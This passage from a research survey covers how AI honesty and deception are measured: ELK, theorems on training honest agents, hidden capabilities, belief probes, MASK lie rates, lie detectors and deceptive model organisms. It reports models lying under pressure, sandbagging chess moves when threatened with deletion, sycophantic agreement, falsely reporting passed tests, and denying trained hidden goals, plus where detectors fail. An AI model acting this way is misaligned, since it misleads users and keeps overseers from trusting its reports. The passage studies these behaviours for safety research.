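The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the model's internal state. A human simulator doesn't need that state beyond what it implies about the observations, so the reward was meant to favour the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses the internal state only as a source of random numbers. If a human who saw the footage would be 90% sure that the diamond was safe, the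 reporter could output "safe" at random 90% of the time and "stolen" otherwise. Its answers would vary with the model's internal state but would carry no more information about the diamond than the footage does.

### The impossibility theorem

In 2026, Friedl and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their diagrams, chance variables describe the world, the decision is the agent's answer, and the utility is the agent's reward in training. Arrows into the decision come from what the agent observes.

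In the main example, an agent receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the readings, but neither the agent nor its developers can observe it. The agent may be able to infer from the readings whether the sun was shining, but the developers can't reward it directly for getting this right, because their feedback can depend only on variables they observe. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

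Accuracy depends on the diagram of the world as it is, and honesty on the diagram of the world as the agent believes it to be. Suppose the agent observes o and answers y to a question about a variable Y. Its answer is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where Pr_A is the probability in the agent's own diagram. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. Friedl and colleagues note that a question could also be asking how confident the agent is, and that honesty would then need a different definition.

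#### How the proof works

In the diagram, the overseer is an evaluator who forms her own best guess and rewards the agent when its answer matches hers. The agent could aim to give the answer most likely to be true, or the answer the evaluator would give. If she is always right during training, the same behaviour is best for both goals, so an agent that aims to match her performs perfectly in training.

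Outside training, she may be wrong about something. The agent that aims to match her then repeats her mistake, while an honest agent contradicts her. A training method is "indifferent" between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. So a method that is indifferent between all agents that perform perfectly in training can't guarantee an honest one. This is the theorem for an error-free evaluator.

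The companion theorem is about an evaluator who, during training, makes mistakes that the agent can learn. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about her answer, given what it observes, differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer always misreads one kind of log line, which makes her wrong on four of the 80 questions she thought she could check. The human simulator now scores 80 and the direct translator 76, so training favours the simulator. If the four mistakes were random slips, the agent couldn't predict them, and its best strategy would still be to say what it believed.

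Correct feedback rewards honesty, even when honest answers are sometimes false. Suppose an infallible video review checks every decision after the match, and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one. The referee who trusts his linesmen does best by following them, which is also honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and accurate answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to determine the truth. Their result doesn't cover the trusting referee, who lacked the information, or the suspicious referee, who lacked the capability.

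#### Assumptions and escapes

Several assumptions limit these results. The questions ask only for the value of a variable. The agent and the developers share the same variables and the same language, so they can't disagree over whether a retried test counts as a pass. The agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because she sees too little of it. Friedl and colleagues call this last assumption overly optimistic.

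The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires that the agent's answer affect its reward only directly, not through anything else the reward depends on. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent whose report changes the evaluator's mind, which is the central case in deception. For example, an agent that can persuade the engineer that her dashboard is out of date can earn the reward by changing her opinion instead of predicting it.

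There are three ways around the error-free theorem. The first is to find a training method that favours honest agents over equally successful imitators, which was the aim of the proposal to reward unpredictable answers. The second is to base the feedback partly on the agent's internal workings. The third is to have an evaluator who never makes mistakes, inside or outside training, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be directly observable. They suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, but don't offer a solution.

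### Claims about what the agent can tell apart

The overseer's blind spots also limit what she can learn from an agent's claims about its own abilities. Mahran describes an agent by its "partition", which sorts everything it might encounter into groups whose members it can't tell apart. The agent must say and do the same thing for every member of a group.

Mahran's worked example has twenty solutions to a problem, one for each combination of a final answer from 0 to 9 and valid or flawed reasoning. A judge who reads only the final answers can't tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer, so she can distinguish only ten kinds. She shows a solution to an agent and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

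Suppose an agent claims that it can tell a 3 from an 8, but misreads every 8 as a 3. The judge shows it one solution ending in 3 and another ending in 8. Both look the same to the agent, so it gives the same reply to both. That reply can't be right for both solutions, which refutes the claim. If the agent replies at random instead, it has at most a one in four chance of being right on both. If the judge shows it each solution five times, its chance of being right every time is at most one in 1,024.

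Suppose an agent falsely claims that it can't tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning. It replies to every solution with a valid one that has the same final answer. An agent that really can't judge the reasoning could give the same replies. If the judge started reading the reasoning herself, she would see the agent fail on every flawed solution, but an agent that really can't judge reasoning would fail on them too. Mahran proves more generally that no test of behaviour can refute a false claim to be unable to tell two things apart.

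With this test, the judge can refute an agent's claim that it can tell two things apart only if she can tell them apart herself and tests that particular pair. The result is also limited to telling things apart, which is necessary for most tasks but not sufficient. An agent that copies its input word for word passes the test without understanding anything.

Honest agents can't fill the gap with better self-reports. If two things look the same to an agent, it can't tell from looking at either one that it is missing a difference. It therefore can't report the difference, even though it can report tasks it has failed.

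An overseer who treats poor results as a sign of concealment will tend to accuse the wrong agents. If she tests every pair, an honest agent that can't make one of her distinctions will fail at least one test, while an agent that can make all of them can pass every test and still hide an ability to make finer ones. To measure how often she wrongly accuses honest agents, she can include some that she knows are weak and hiding nothing, and count how many her method flags.

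The result assumes perfect concealment. A real agent has to know how a weaker one would behave, and it may make mistakes. But a mistake shows only that the agent differs from that weaker one, not that it is hiding anything. Several experiments that Mahran reviews found that retraining an agent or adding random noise to its internal parameters can bring back a hidden ability. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the altered agent is a different system from the one under test.

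### Does a language model have beliefs?

Calling a report honest or dishonest assumes that the agent has beliefs, which some researchers doubt for language models. Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards a system for with how the system does it. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. A language model might similarly track the truth because that helps it predict text, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

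#### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. Researchers do this with a probe, a small separate program that reads the model's internal activity while it processes a sentence and outputs whether the model represents the sentence as true. They propose four standards for deciding whether what the probe reads is like a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
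- Coherence: it stays consistent when someone rephrases, negates or combines sentences.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes for accuracy, and the probes scored well, but the test sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough on its own either, because the opinions of most Westerners are also fairly coherent.

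The problem of the 80 questions also arises inside the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on cases where the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. Such a probe can't distinguish the true answer from the expected one, and testing it on more cases of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem. A tester needs cases where the two answers differ. Feedback based on a model's internals therefore escapes the impossibility theorem only if someone has first checked what the probe detects.

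Researchers test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it choose the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

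Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and their behavior changed reliably when their internal activity was altered along the direction the probe had found. Coherence was only moderate, so a probe may give different answers to different wordings of the same question. The models met the uniformity standard when the probes were trained on varied data. Overall, the results are good evidence that large models have something belief-like.

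#### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that these standards can't distinguish believing a statement from merely accepting it. Accepting a statement means acting as if it were true, whether or not you believe it. During a trial, for example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. Like beliefs, acceptances can guide action, fit together and cover many subjects. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake. So researchers have to watch how a model behaves in many contexts.

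The objection matters for honesty tests. Suppose an agent follows an instruction in a planning document to assume that all the tests will pass. A probe might find that the agent represents "all the tests passed" as true. If the agent reports this to the engineer as a fact, the probe result would be evidence that the report is honest, even though the agent had only accepted the assumption.

#### Predicting behaviour from a single belief

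Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for beliefs using behaviour alone, though Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that behaviour would be enough. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case, judging how likely something was in three and making a decision in the other 13.

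If a model has a belief about a case, a single number for its degree of belief should predict all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder estimated that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for small models, which were also more easily swayed by wording and often needed to be surer before acting if the prompt described the decision as a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

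Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all these predictions and still deny that the models believe anything. But a tester doesn't need to settle that question. To call a report dishonest, she needs something stable in the model for the report to contradict, and the most capable models appear to have it. *The MASK Benchmark* relies on a similar argument and found that larger models gave consistent answers more often.

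The experiment gives less support for trusting a model's reports of its beliefs when the model has a reason to mislead. Even in Werewolf, the models answered as players who wanted to find the werewolf. An agent that would lie to the engineer about a failed test might also lie to a tester who asks how likely it is that the test failed. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* also warns that a model may lie or make things up when asked about its beliefs.

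Beliefs can also differ between two conversations with the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A tester who asks her neutral question in a fresh conversation may therefore measure a different belief from the one the agent held when it wrote its report.

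## Tests that compare an AI's statements with its own beliefs

An engineer who checks a model's reports against her own beliefs may mistake an honest disagreement for a lie. Many honesty tests avoid this by comparing the same model's answers in two conversations. In one, the tester asks a neutral question, giving the model no reason to mislead anyone, and takes the answer as the model's elicited belief. In the other, she asks about the same fact but gives the model a reason to say something false.

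Suppose an overseer shows a model a log in which test 17 failed and asks whether all the tests passed. The model says no. In a new conversation, the overseer shows it the same log, adds that the company will lose a contract if the release is late, and has a customer ask the same question. If the model now says yes, its statement conflicts with its elicited belief. If it had said yes both times, it would have been honest but inaccurate. If it tells the customer to ask someone else, it has evaded the question.

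### MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* applies this design to 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. It uses the traditional definition of lying, which requires the speaker to intend that the receiver believe the statement. Each example has a factual claim, the correct answer, a few neutral questions and a human-written "pressure prompt" meant to tempt the model into stating a falsehood.

There are six types of pressure prompt. One makes the model speak for a company or public figure with something to hide, another gives it private facts and a reason to deny them, and a third challenges it about a falsehood it has already told. The other three ask it to invent statistics, continue a misleading draft, or write disinformation.

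The testers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the claim. A second language model reads each answer and notes which version of the claim the answer affirms, and a program compares the results. When people labelled 150 examples, their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

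*The MASK Benchmark* tested 30 models available in early 2025, and most lied in more than a third of the examples. These five show how much the results varied:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded, or had no belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% |

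The benchmark's honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so evasions and cases where it had no consistent belief both raise the score. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored highest of the models tested, at 86.9%. It was openly honest in only one example out of seven, but it often had no consistent belief to contradict.

The best-known finding of *The MASK Benchmark* is that models trained with more computing power know more but score lower on honesty. Part of that pattern comes from small models that have no beliefs to lie about. When the paper excluded those cases, the correlation was weaker but still negative. It disappeared in a stricter version of the test, which ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. Lie rates were also much higher in that version, rising from 44.5% to 63.0% for GPT-4o, so a single run can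 miss many lies.

The rates don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs, which helped build the benchmark, the prompt writers worked adversarially against a list of models that included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online companion to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic used the benchmark's own score, these rates count evasive answers as honest. In *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, one researcher reran the test on seven newer models from several companies. Most fitted the old pattern, in which honesty falls as computing power rises, but two were far more honest than that pattern would suggest.

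Progress hasn't been steady either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often asserts something it knows is false when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, written before the conversation starts) asks it to and it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless.

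### What counts as evidence of belief

MASK measures a belief in one conversation and a statement in another. Xiao and colleagues' "honesty bug" instead depends on what the model judged to be true when it made the statement. They write the definition as a formula:

HB(x, y, j) is 1 if F(x) = 1 and S(j_p, p) ≠ S(y, p) for some claim p, and 0 otherwise.

Here x is the task and its context, y is the model's output, and j_p is the model's judgment about p when it makes its final claim. S is 1 if the judgment or output affirms p and 0 if it denies p. F(x) is 1 if the situation requires a faithful report. In the test-suite example, p is "all the tests passed", and S is 0 for the agent's judgment but 1 for its report. F(x) is 1 because the engineer wanted the truth, so this counts as a bug.

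The definition covers only claims that the model clearly affirms or denies. It excludes omissions, hints and overstated confidence. It also excludes a false claim by an agent playing Werewolf, because the game permits deception and F(x) is therefore 0. An agent that changes its mind while reasoning has no bug if its final claim matches its final judgment.

Xiao and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence for j_p, the model's judgment when it made the claim. Direct evidence is the unsummarized reasoning that the model wrote while producing the claim. Indirect evidence includes answers to later questions, but the tester must justify treating a later answer as a sign of the earlier judgment. If the tester has neither kind of evidence, the verdict must be "inconclusive", even when the log proves that the report was false.

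MASK handles missing evidence differently, by counting a model with no measurable belief as not having lied. Testers need to count inconclusive cases separately. For example, suppose a tester can read an agent's reasoning in all 100 runs and finds 12 honesty bugs. After an update, she can read it in only 50 runs and finds 6. The number of bugs has halved, but the rate among the runs she can judge is still 12%.

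A model's written reasoning isn't always reliable. Xiao and colleagues cite a report by the company Cohere in which a model tried to upload data to an outside server, although its reasoning described answering without using tools. They therefore don't treat the absence of a visible conflict as proof of honesty.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, test for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes are false, whatever its purpose in making them. They say that a model believes something if it meets any one of three criteria:

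- **Contextual evidence:** the conversation so far contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- **Neutral elicitation:** the model very probably says it once the tester removes the pressure and changes as little else as possible.
- **Training:** the model did well in training that it could do well in only by absorbing the fact.

Neutral elicitation is MASK's method with a tighter control, because the two conversations should differ only in the pressure. The contextual criterion is much easier to apply, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used it to build a set of 163,016 labelled transcripts. But it assumes that the model understood the evidence. An agent that misreads the failing line in its context would count as knowingly stating a falsehood, though it made an honest mistake. That risk is small for a capable model in a short conversation, but larger for an agent with a 40,000-line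 log.

### Lie detectors

Outside a test, an engineer usually has only the conversation in which the agent made its report. Researchers therefore use labelled lies to build lie detectors, which score how likely each statement is to be a lie. Some detectors are language models that read the transcript, and others are probes like those used to look for beliefs inside a model.

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test such detectors on varied lies. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if the model believes the statement is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) explain in *Did you lie?* that some of the models lie because of a prompt and others because researchers trained them to. In one setting, the model gives a wrong answer to a science question from a user who says she wants to build a biological weapon. In another,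 it conceals what it believes about the user's gender. Two leading kinds of detector did little better than chance in many of the settings.

One possible reason was that earlier researchers had trained their detectors on lies that other models or people had written. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. They collected lies that models had told in their own words, then trained the same models to recognise them.

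#### Collecting and labelling the lies

Hopkins and colleagues used 12 settings and about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. As in MASK, they asked a model a neutral question, asked again under pressure and checked whether the answers contradicted each other. They also challenged the model with a question such as "Are you sure?" to see whether it would keep its answer.

Some settings came directly from MASK. In a chess setting, the system prompt warned that the developers would delete the model if its rating rose above a limit, and the model chose a worse move than it had chosen without the threat. This is sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. Another setting used worked examples to teach the model that a star marks the correct option. When the star was on a wrong option, the model chose that option and gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the star.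 In the sycophancy settings, a user stated a wrong opinion and the model agreed, although it had answered correctly before.

The lie rates depended more on the setting than on model size. Every model lied in over 76% of the sandbagging examples, while the rates in the sycophancy settings stayed below about 32%. Qwen3-235B lied in 20.1% of examples overall and GPT-OSS-120B in 41.7%.

Hopkins and colleagues first labelled examples automatically, for instance by counting a change in an answer towards the user's opinion as a lie. They then had GPT-5 review the labels with all the background information, and about a quarter changed. Many of these were in the sycophancy settings, where adding an opinion to a question sometimes changed the answer at random. The automatic rule had counted every random change towards the user's opinion as a lie.

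Even the revised labels are uncertain. To choose a reviewer, one person labelled about ten examples of each main kind of lie, and GPT-5 agreed with her on between 60% and 100% of them. GPT-5's instructions also listed omissions, evasions and half-truths as lies, which neither MASK nor the honesty-bug definition does.

#### Reading an AUROC

The study reports its results as AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If every lie is paired with every honest statement, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the lie the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

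An AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks statements. To act on the scores, an engineer has to choose a cut-off above which she treats a report as a lie, and she can't work out where to put the cut-off from a good ranking alone. How often the detector's flags are correct also depends on how common lies are. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, 20 of them lies, and the detector flags 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest reports. It will flag 18 lies and 98 honest reports, so most of its flags will be wrong.

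#### What the detectors learned

Hopkins and colleagues trained models from the Gemma 3 family on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the rest. On the kinds used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without training. Neither longer training nor more varied examples closed the gap.

The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like. A detector trained on false denials of one ability worked well on deliberately bad chess moves, where the AI also pretends to be weak, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. An engineer who trains a detector on lies about test results therefore has little reason to trust it on lies about which files the agent deleted.

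Large models could often detect lies without special training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked about its own transcripts. Across model sizes, models did better when asked whether "the assistant" in a transcript was lying than when asked "Did you lie?"

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when asked about "you". It may also be unable to tell why it gave an answer. A model that chose the starred option may not know that the star influenced it, whereas a reader of the transcript can see the star. But the simplest "Did you lie?" prompt also required a single-letter answer, while the simplest third-person prompt let the model reason first and give a score out of 100. These differences may explain some of the third-person prompt's advantage.

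### Are the labelled lies really lies?

A test of a deception detector is only as reliable as the labels on its examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and they raise three objections to the existing ones. Strategic deception here means a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

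#### Reflexes

Smith and colleagues care most about detecting deception that relies on a view of what someone else will think, as a poker player's bluff does. Many test cases may be more like a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. For example, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model probably just responds to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

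If the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests the whining is a learned habit. The equivalent test for a model is to change what the listener believes and see whether the false answer changes too.

Researchers usually respond by looking for knowing falsehoods and leaving intention aside. Every lie involves a knowing falsehood, so a good detector of these would still catch strategic lies. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising, but point out that a reflex can also produce a statement that has nothing to do with the model's beliefs. The model that misleads Alice may "know" the right answer, or its training may have taught it that the right answer is different when Alice is asking.

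Cooney and colleagues tried to meet this objection by checking beliefs more carefully. They studied seven families of "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave for study, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 of their own. One family secretly believes that the user is a woman. When she asks it to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form and cites her gender in its reasoning as the basis for that choice. When she asks whether it thinks she is male or female, it says it has no information.

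The translation is good evidence because the belief affects a task that doesn't ask about it. On tasks unlike those in training, the gender models acted on the intended belief 60% of the time in the older version and 78% in the newer one. A model trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

Detectors did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

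| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from earlier work | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The earlier probe still ranked the trained lies fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the cut-off that Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary text was in the wrong place.

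A language model that read the reasoning as well as the answers reached 0.82 on the trained lies. That figure is partly circular, since Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge the more general problem that researchers can't prove a model believes the opposite of what it says without some way of detecting the lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some existing method can detect. Smith and colleagues also warn that researchers who label lies from written reasoning will count any deception the model doesn't write down as honest.

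Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results with probes trained on their much larger set of falsehoods. They tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. All eight models denied having hidden goals, and on five of them the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997. In one comparison, two models denied having a goal that only one of them had, and the probe could distinguish the lie from the honest denial. The test used only lies that were clear from the model's reasoning, so it may have left out the hardest cases. Still, it shows that Cooney and colleagues' low scores weren't the limit of what probes can do.

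#### Role-play

In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else is supposed to know about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it said that all the documents were safe, which MASK would score as a lie. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice between the lines of speech, as a novelist might. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to the President.

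They then asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Larger and newer models mostly found the MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of real ones. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. These questions may have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't prove that a model is suspicious while answering as the guard.

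*The MASK Benchmark*, however, offers some evidence that GPT-4o knowingly gave false answers under pressure. After it had responded to the pressure prompts, the testers sent a message meant to take it out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest, so it could evidently still identify the truth. But an actor would also say after a performance that his lines were false, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o was trying to deceive anyone.

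Hopkins and colleagues kept role-play in their data partly because deception in real use might arise from it. Companies deploy models in roles, such as a customer-service agent with a name and a manner of speaking. If a model in such a role tells a customer that a recalled medicine is safe, she is misled whether or not the model treats the job as acting. This is a good reason to measure the behaviour, but it doesn't settle what a detector trained on role-play data has learned to detect.

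#### Changed beliefs

A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then said that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" had a much weaker effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. A test that measured Gemini's belief in a neutral conversation would have recorded its claim to be Qwen as a lie, even though Gemini probably believed the claim when it made it.

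MASK tries to prevent this by leaving out prompts that claim to present new evidence. Cooney and colleagues apply a stricter rule and count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the contrary in the same context. Some other researchers count it as a lie if the model expresses the contrary belief in any context.

A probe's results can depend heavily on context. In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on a free plan. Their probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials of the same goal to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal when it is talking to a free customer, though the probe may just have failed there.

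If they are right, a tester who learns about the goal in one kind of conversation can't assume that a denial in another kind is a lie.

### What the listener knows

All these tests examine what the speaker believes, but they cover what the listener believes much less, although MASK defines a lie partly by what the speaker wants a receiver to believe. *The MASK Benchmark* says that its examples build in the intent to mislead and that the test doesn't check for it. Whether a model could have had that intent depends on who it thought it was addressing and what it thought that person knew.

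| Test | Who is listening | What the listener seems to know |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, factual questions | A member of the public asking a spokesperson | Not the answer, though some have heard rumours |
| MASK, the White House guard | The President | That there may have been a breach |
| MASK, disinformation | The user who asks for the text | Often that the text will be false |
| Liars' Bench, dangerous science | A user who says she is building a weapon | Not the answer, but that the model has a reason to mislead her |
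| Hopkins and colleagues, sycophancy | A user with a wrong opinion | She is misinformed |
| Cooney and colleagues, gender | The user | Her own gender, but not what the model believes about it |

In each case, only the wording of the prompt indicates what the listener knows. None of the scoring rules described here accounts for this knowledge, so the published lie rates combine cases where the listener is uninformed, suspicious, misinformed or openly informed.

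In the sycophancy examples, the user is already misinformed, so the model's agreement deceives her only if she would otherwise have changed her mind. In the gender examples, the model's false statement is about its own belief, so it can deceive the user about that belief even though she knows her own gender.

The weapon example is complicated in a different way, because the user tells the model that a wrong answer would prevent harm, which gives it reason to think she will be wary of its answer. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt her plan. Since it told her what it was doing, it is very unlikely to have been trying to fool her. They think it was probably reconciling its reluctance to help with her instruction to reply with one letter.

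#### If the listener openly knows the truth

Suppose the engineer is openly told that a test failed, and the agent then tells her that all the tests passed. She may have asked for a true report or for this false one, perhaps because she needs an example of a bad status report for a training course.

| Standard | She wants a true report | She asked for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| MASK's definition of a lie | Not a lie, if the agent doesn't expect her to believe it | Not a lie |
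| MASK's scoring | Lie | Lie |
| Hopkins and colleagues' labelling rules | Lie | Lie |
| Honesty bug | Bug | No bug |
| Knowing falsehood | Yes | Only if the text counts as an assertion |

MASK's scoring doesn't match its definition because the program compares only the statement and the belief. Hopkins and colleagues told their reviewer not to infer intent, so what the listener knows can't affect its verdict. The honesty-bug formula distinguishes between the two requests through F(x), which represents what the situation requires of the agent, not what the engineer knows. If she wanted a true report, a false one is still a bug even when she can tell it is false. That suits a developer who wants every report to be reliable, but a count of such bugs doesn't show how many could have misled anyone.

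Requests for falsehoods are common enough to affect the results. Scale Labs says that between 15% and 25% of the prompts in most of MASK's categories ask directly for a statement that contradicts the model's belief. For disinformation, the share is about half. The person who requests the falsehood may not be the person who reads it, so the reader doesn't always know it is false. If a company's system prompt tells an agent to falsely assure customers that a product passed its safety tests, an agent that complies is lying to the customers, even though the company knows the truth. Similarly, a false article may deceive its readers even though the user who requested it for publication knows it is false.

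So no one can judge how serious Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.1 is without this information. A model that follows a system prompt asking for a false claim could be deceiving a user who can't see the prompt, or it could be playing a part in a game that the user set up.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept evidence from earlier in the conversation as a sign of what the model believes. This evidence is convenient, but the listener may have read it too. A tester studying attempted deception should therefore use evidence that only the model can see, such as the output of a tool, and record who could see the evidence in each example.

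In a role-play test, the real listener may know more than the character the model is addressing. The President in MASK's story doesn't know whether the documents are safe. But if Gemini believes a researcher invented the scene, it is answering someone who wrote both the incident and the question and can't be deceived about either. So a tester has to consider whom the model believes it is talking to, as well as what the character in the prompt knows.

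She could learn more by running each pressure prompt in two versions, one with an uninformed listener and one in which the listener has just quoted the correct answer. If the model stops making the false statement in the second version, its behaviour depends on what it can expect the listener to believe, as the poker player's does. If it keeps making the statement, it is more likely to be following a reflex or an instruction. It could still be telling a bald-faced lie for another purpose, such as getting a denial on record, so she would also need to vary what the false statement could achieve.

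## Tests that measure what the listener comes to believe

The tests described so far compare what a model says with what it believes. Other researchers look at how the statement affects the listener, because deception, unlike lying, requires that the listener actually be misled.

### Deception in causal games

Much of this work starts from Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition, under which an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes her to have a false belief that the agent doesn't share. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) apply this definition to small games, which they draw as causal diagrams like those of Friedl and colleagues, but with more than one decision-maker.

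In one game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the defender knows which. It either holds its ground or retreats. An attacker sees what the defender does and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points if the attacker stays away, and 1 point for holding its ground when strong or retreating when weak. A weak defender that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked, and gets 1 point, while one that holds its ground gets 2. So the defender always holds its ground, and the attacker never attacks.

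Sahbane and colleagues define belief and intention by what the players would do in other circumstances. The attacker believes that the defender is strong if it acts as it would after seeing that the defender was strong, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was weak. The defender intends to prevent the attack if it would have behaved honestly if the attacker had been certain to stay away. Under these definitions, a weak defender that holds its ground deceives the attacker. A researcher can apply the definitions to a program without deciding whether it has a mind.

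This deception doesn't change the attacker's probabilities. Strong and weak defenders both hold their ground, so after seeing a defender do this, the attacker still thinks there is a 90% chance that the defender is strong. The weak defender has only avoided retreating, which would have revealed that it was weak.

Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues applied Ward's definition to language models in the summer of 2023. They trained models using a judge that was systematically wrong about fruit and right about other subjects. They then tested what a model believed by changing the text it was answering from. A trained version of GPT-3.5 answered that apples were high in potassium when the text described them as low in it, and "not a good source" when the text described them as high in it. The model's answer changed with the text and contradicted it each time, which Hofstätter and colleagues count as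 lying.

They argue only informally that the model meant to deceive, on the grounds that its training rewarded answers the judge took to be true. Another difficulty is that the judge was misinformed from the start, so the model may have lied to the judge without deceiving it.

### Measuring a listener's beliefs in dialogue

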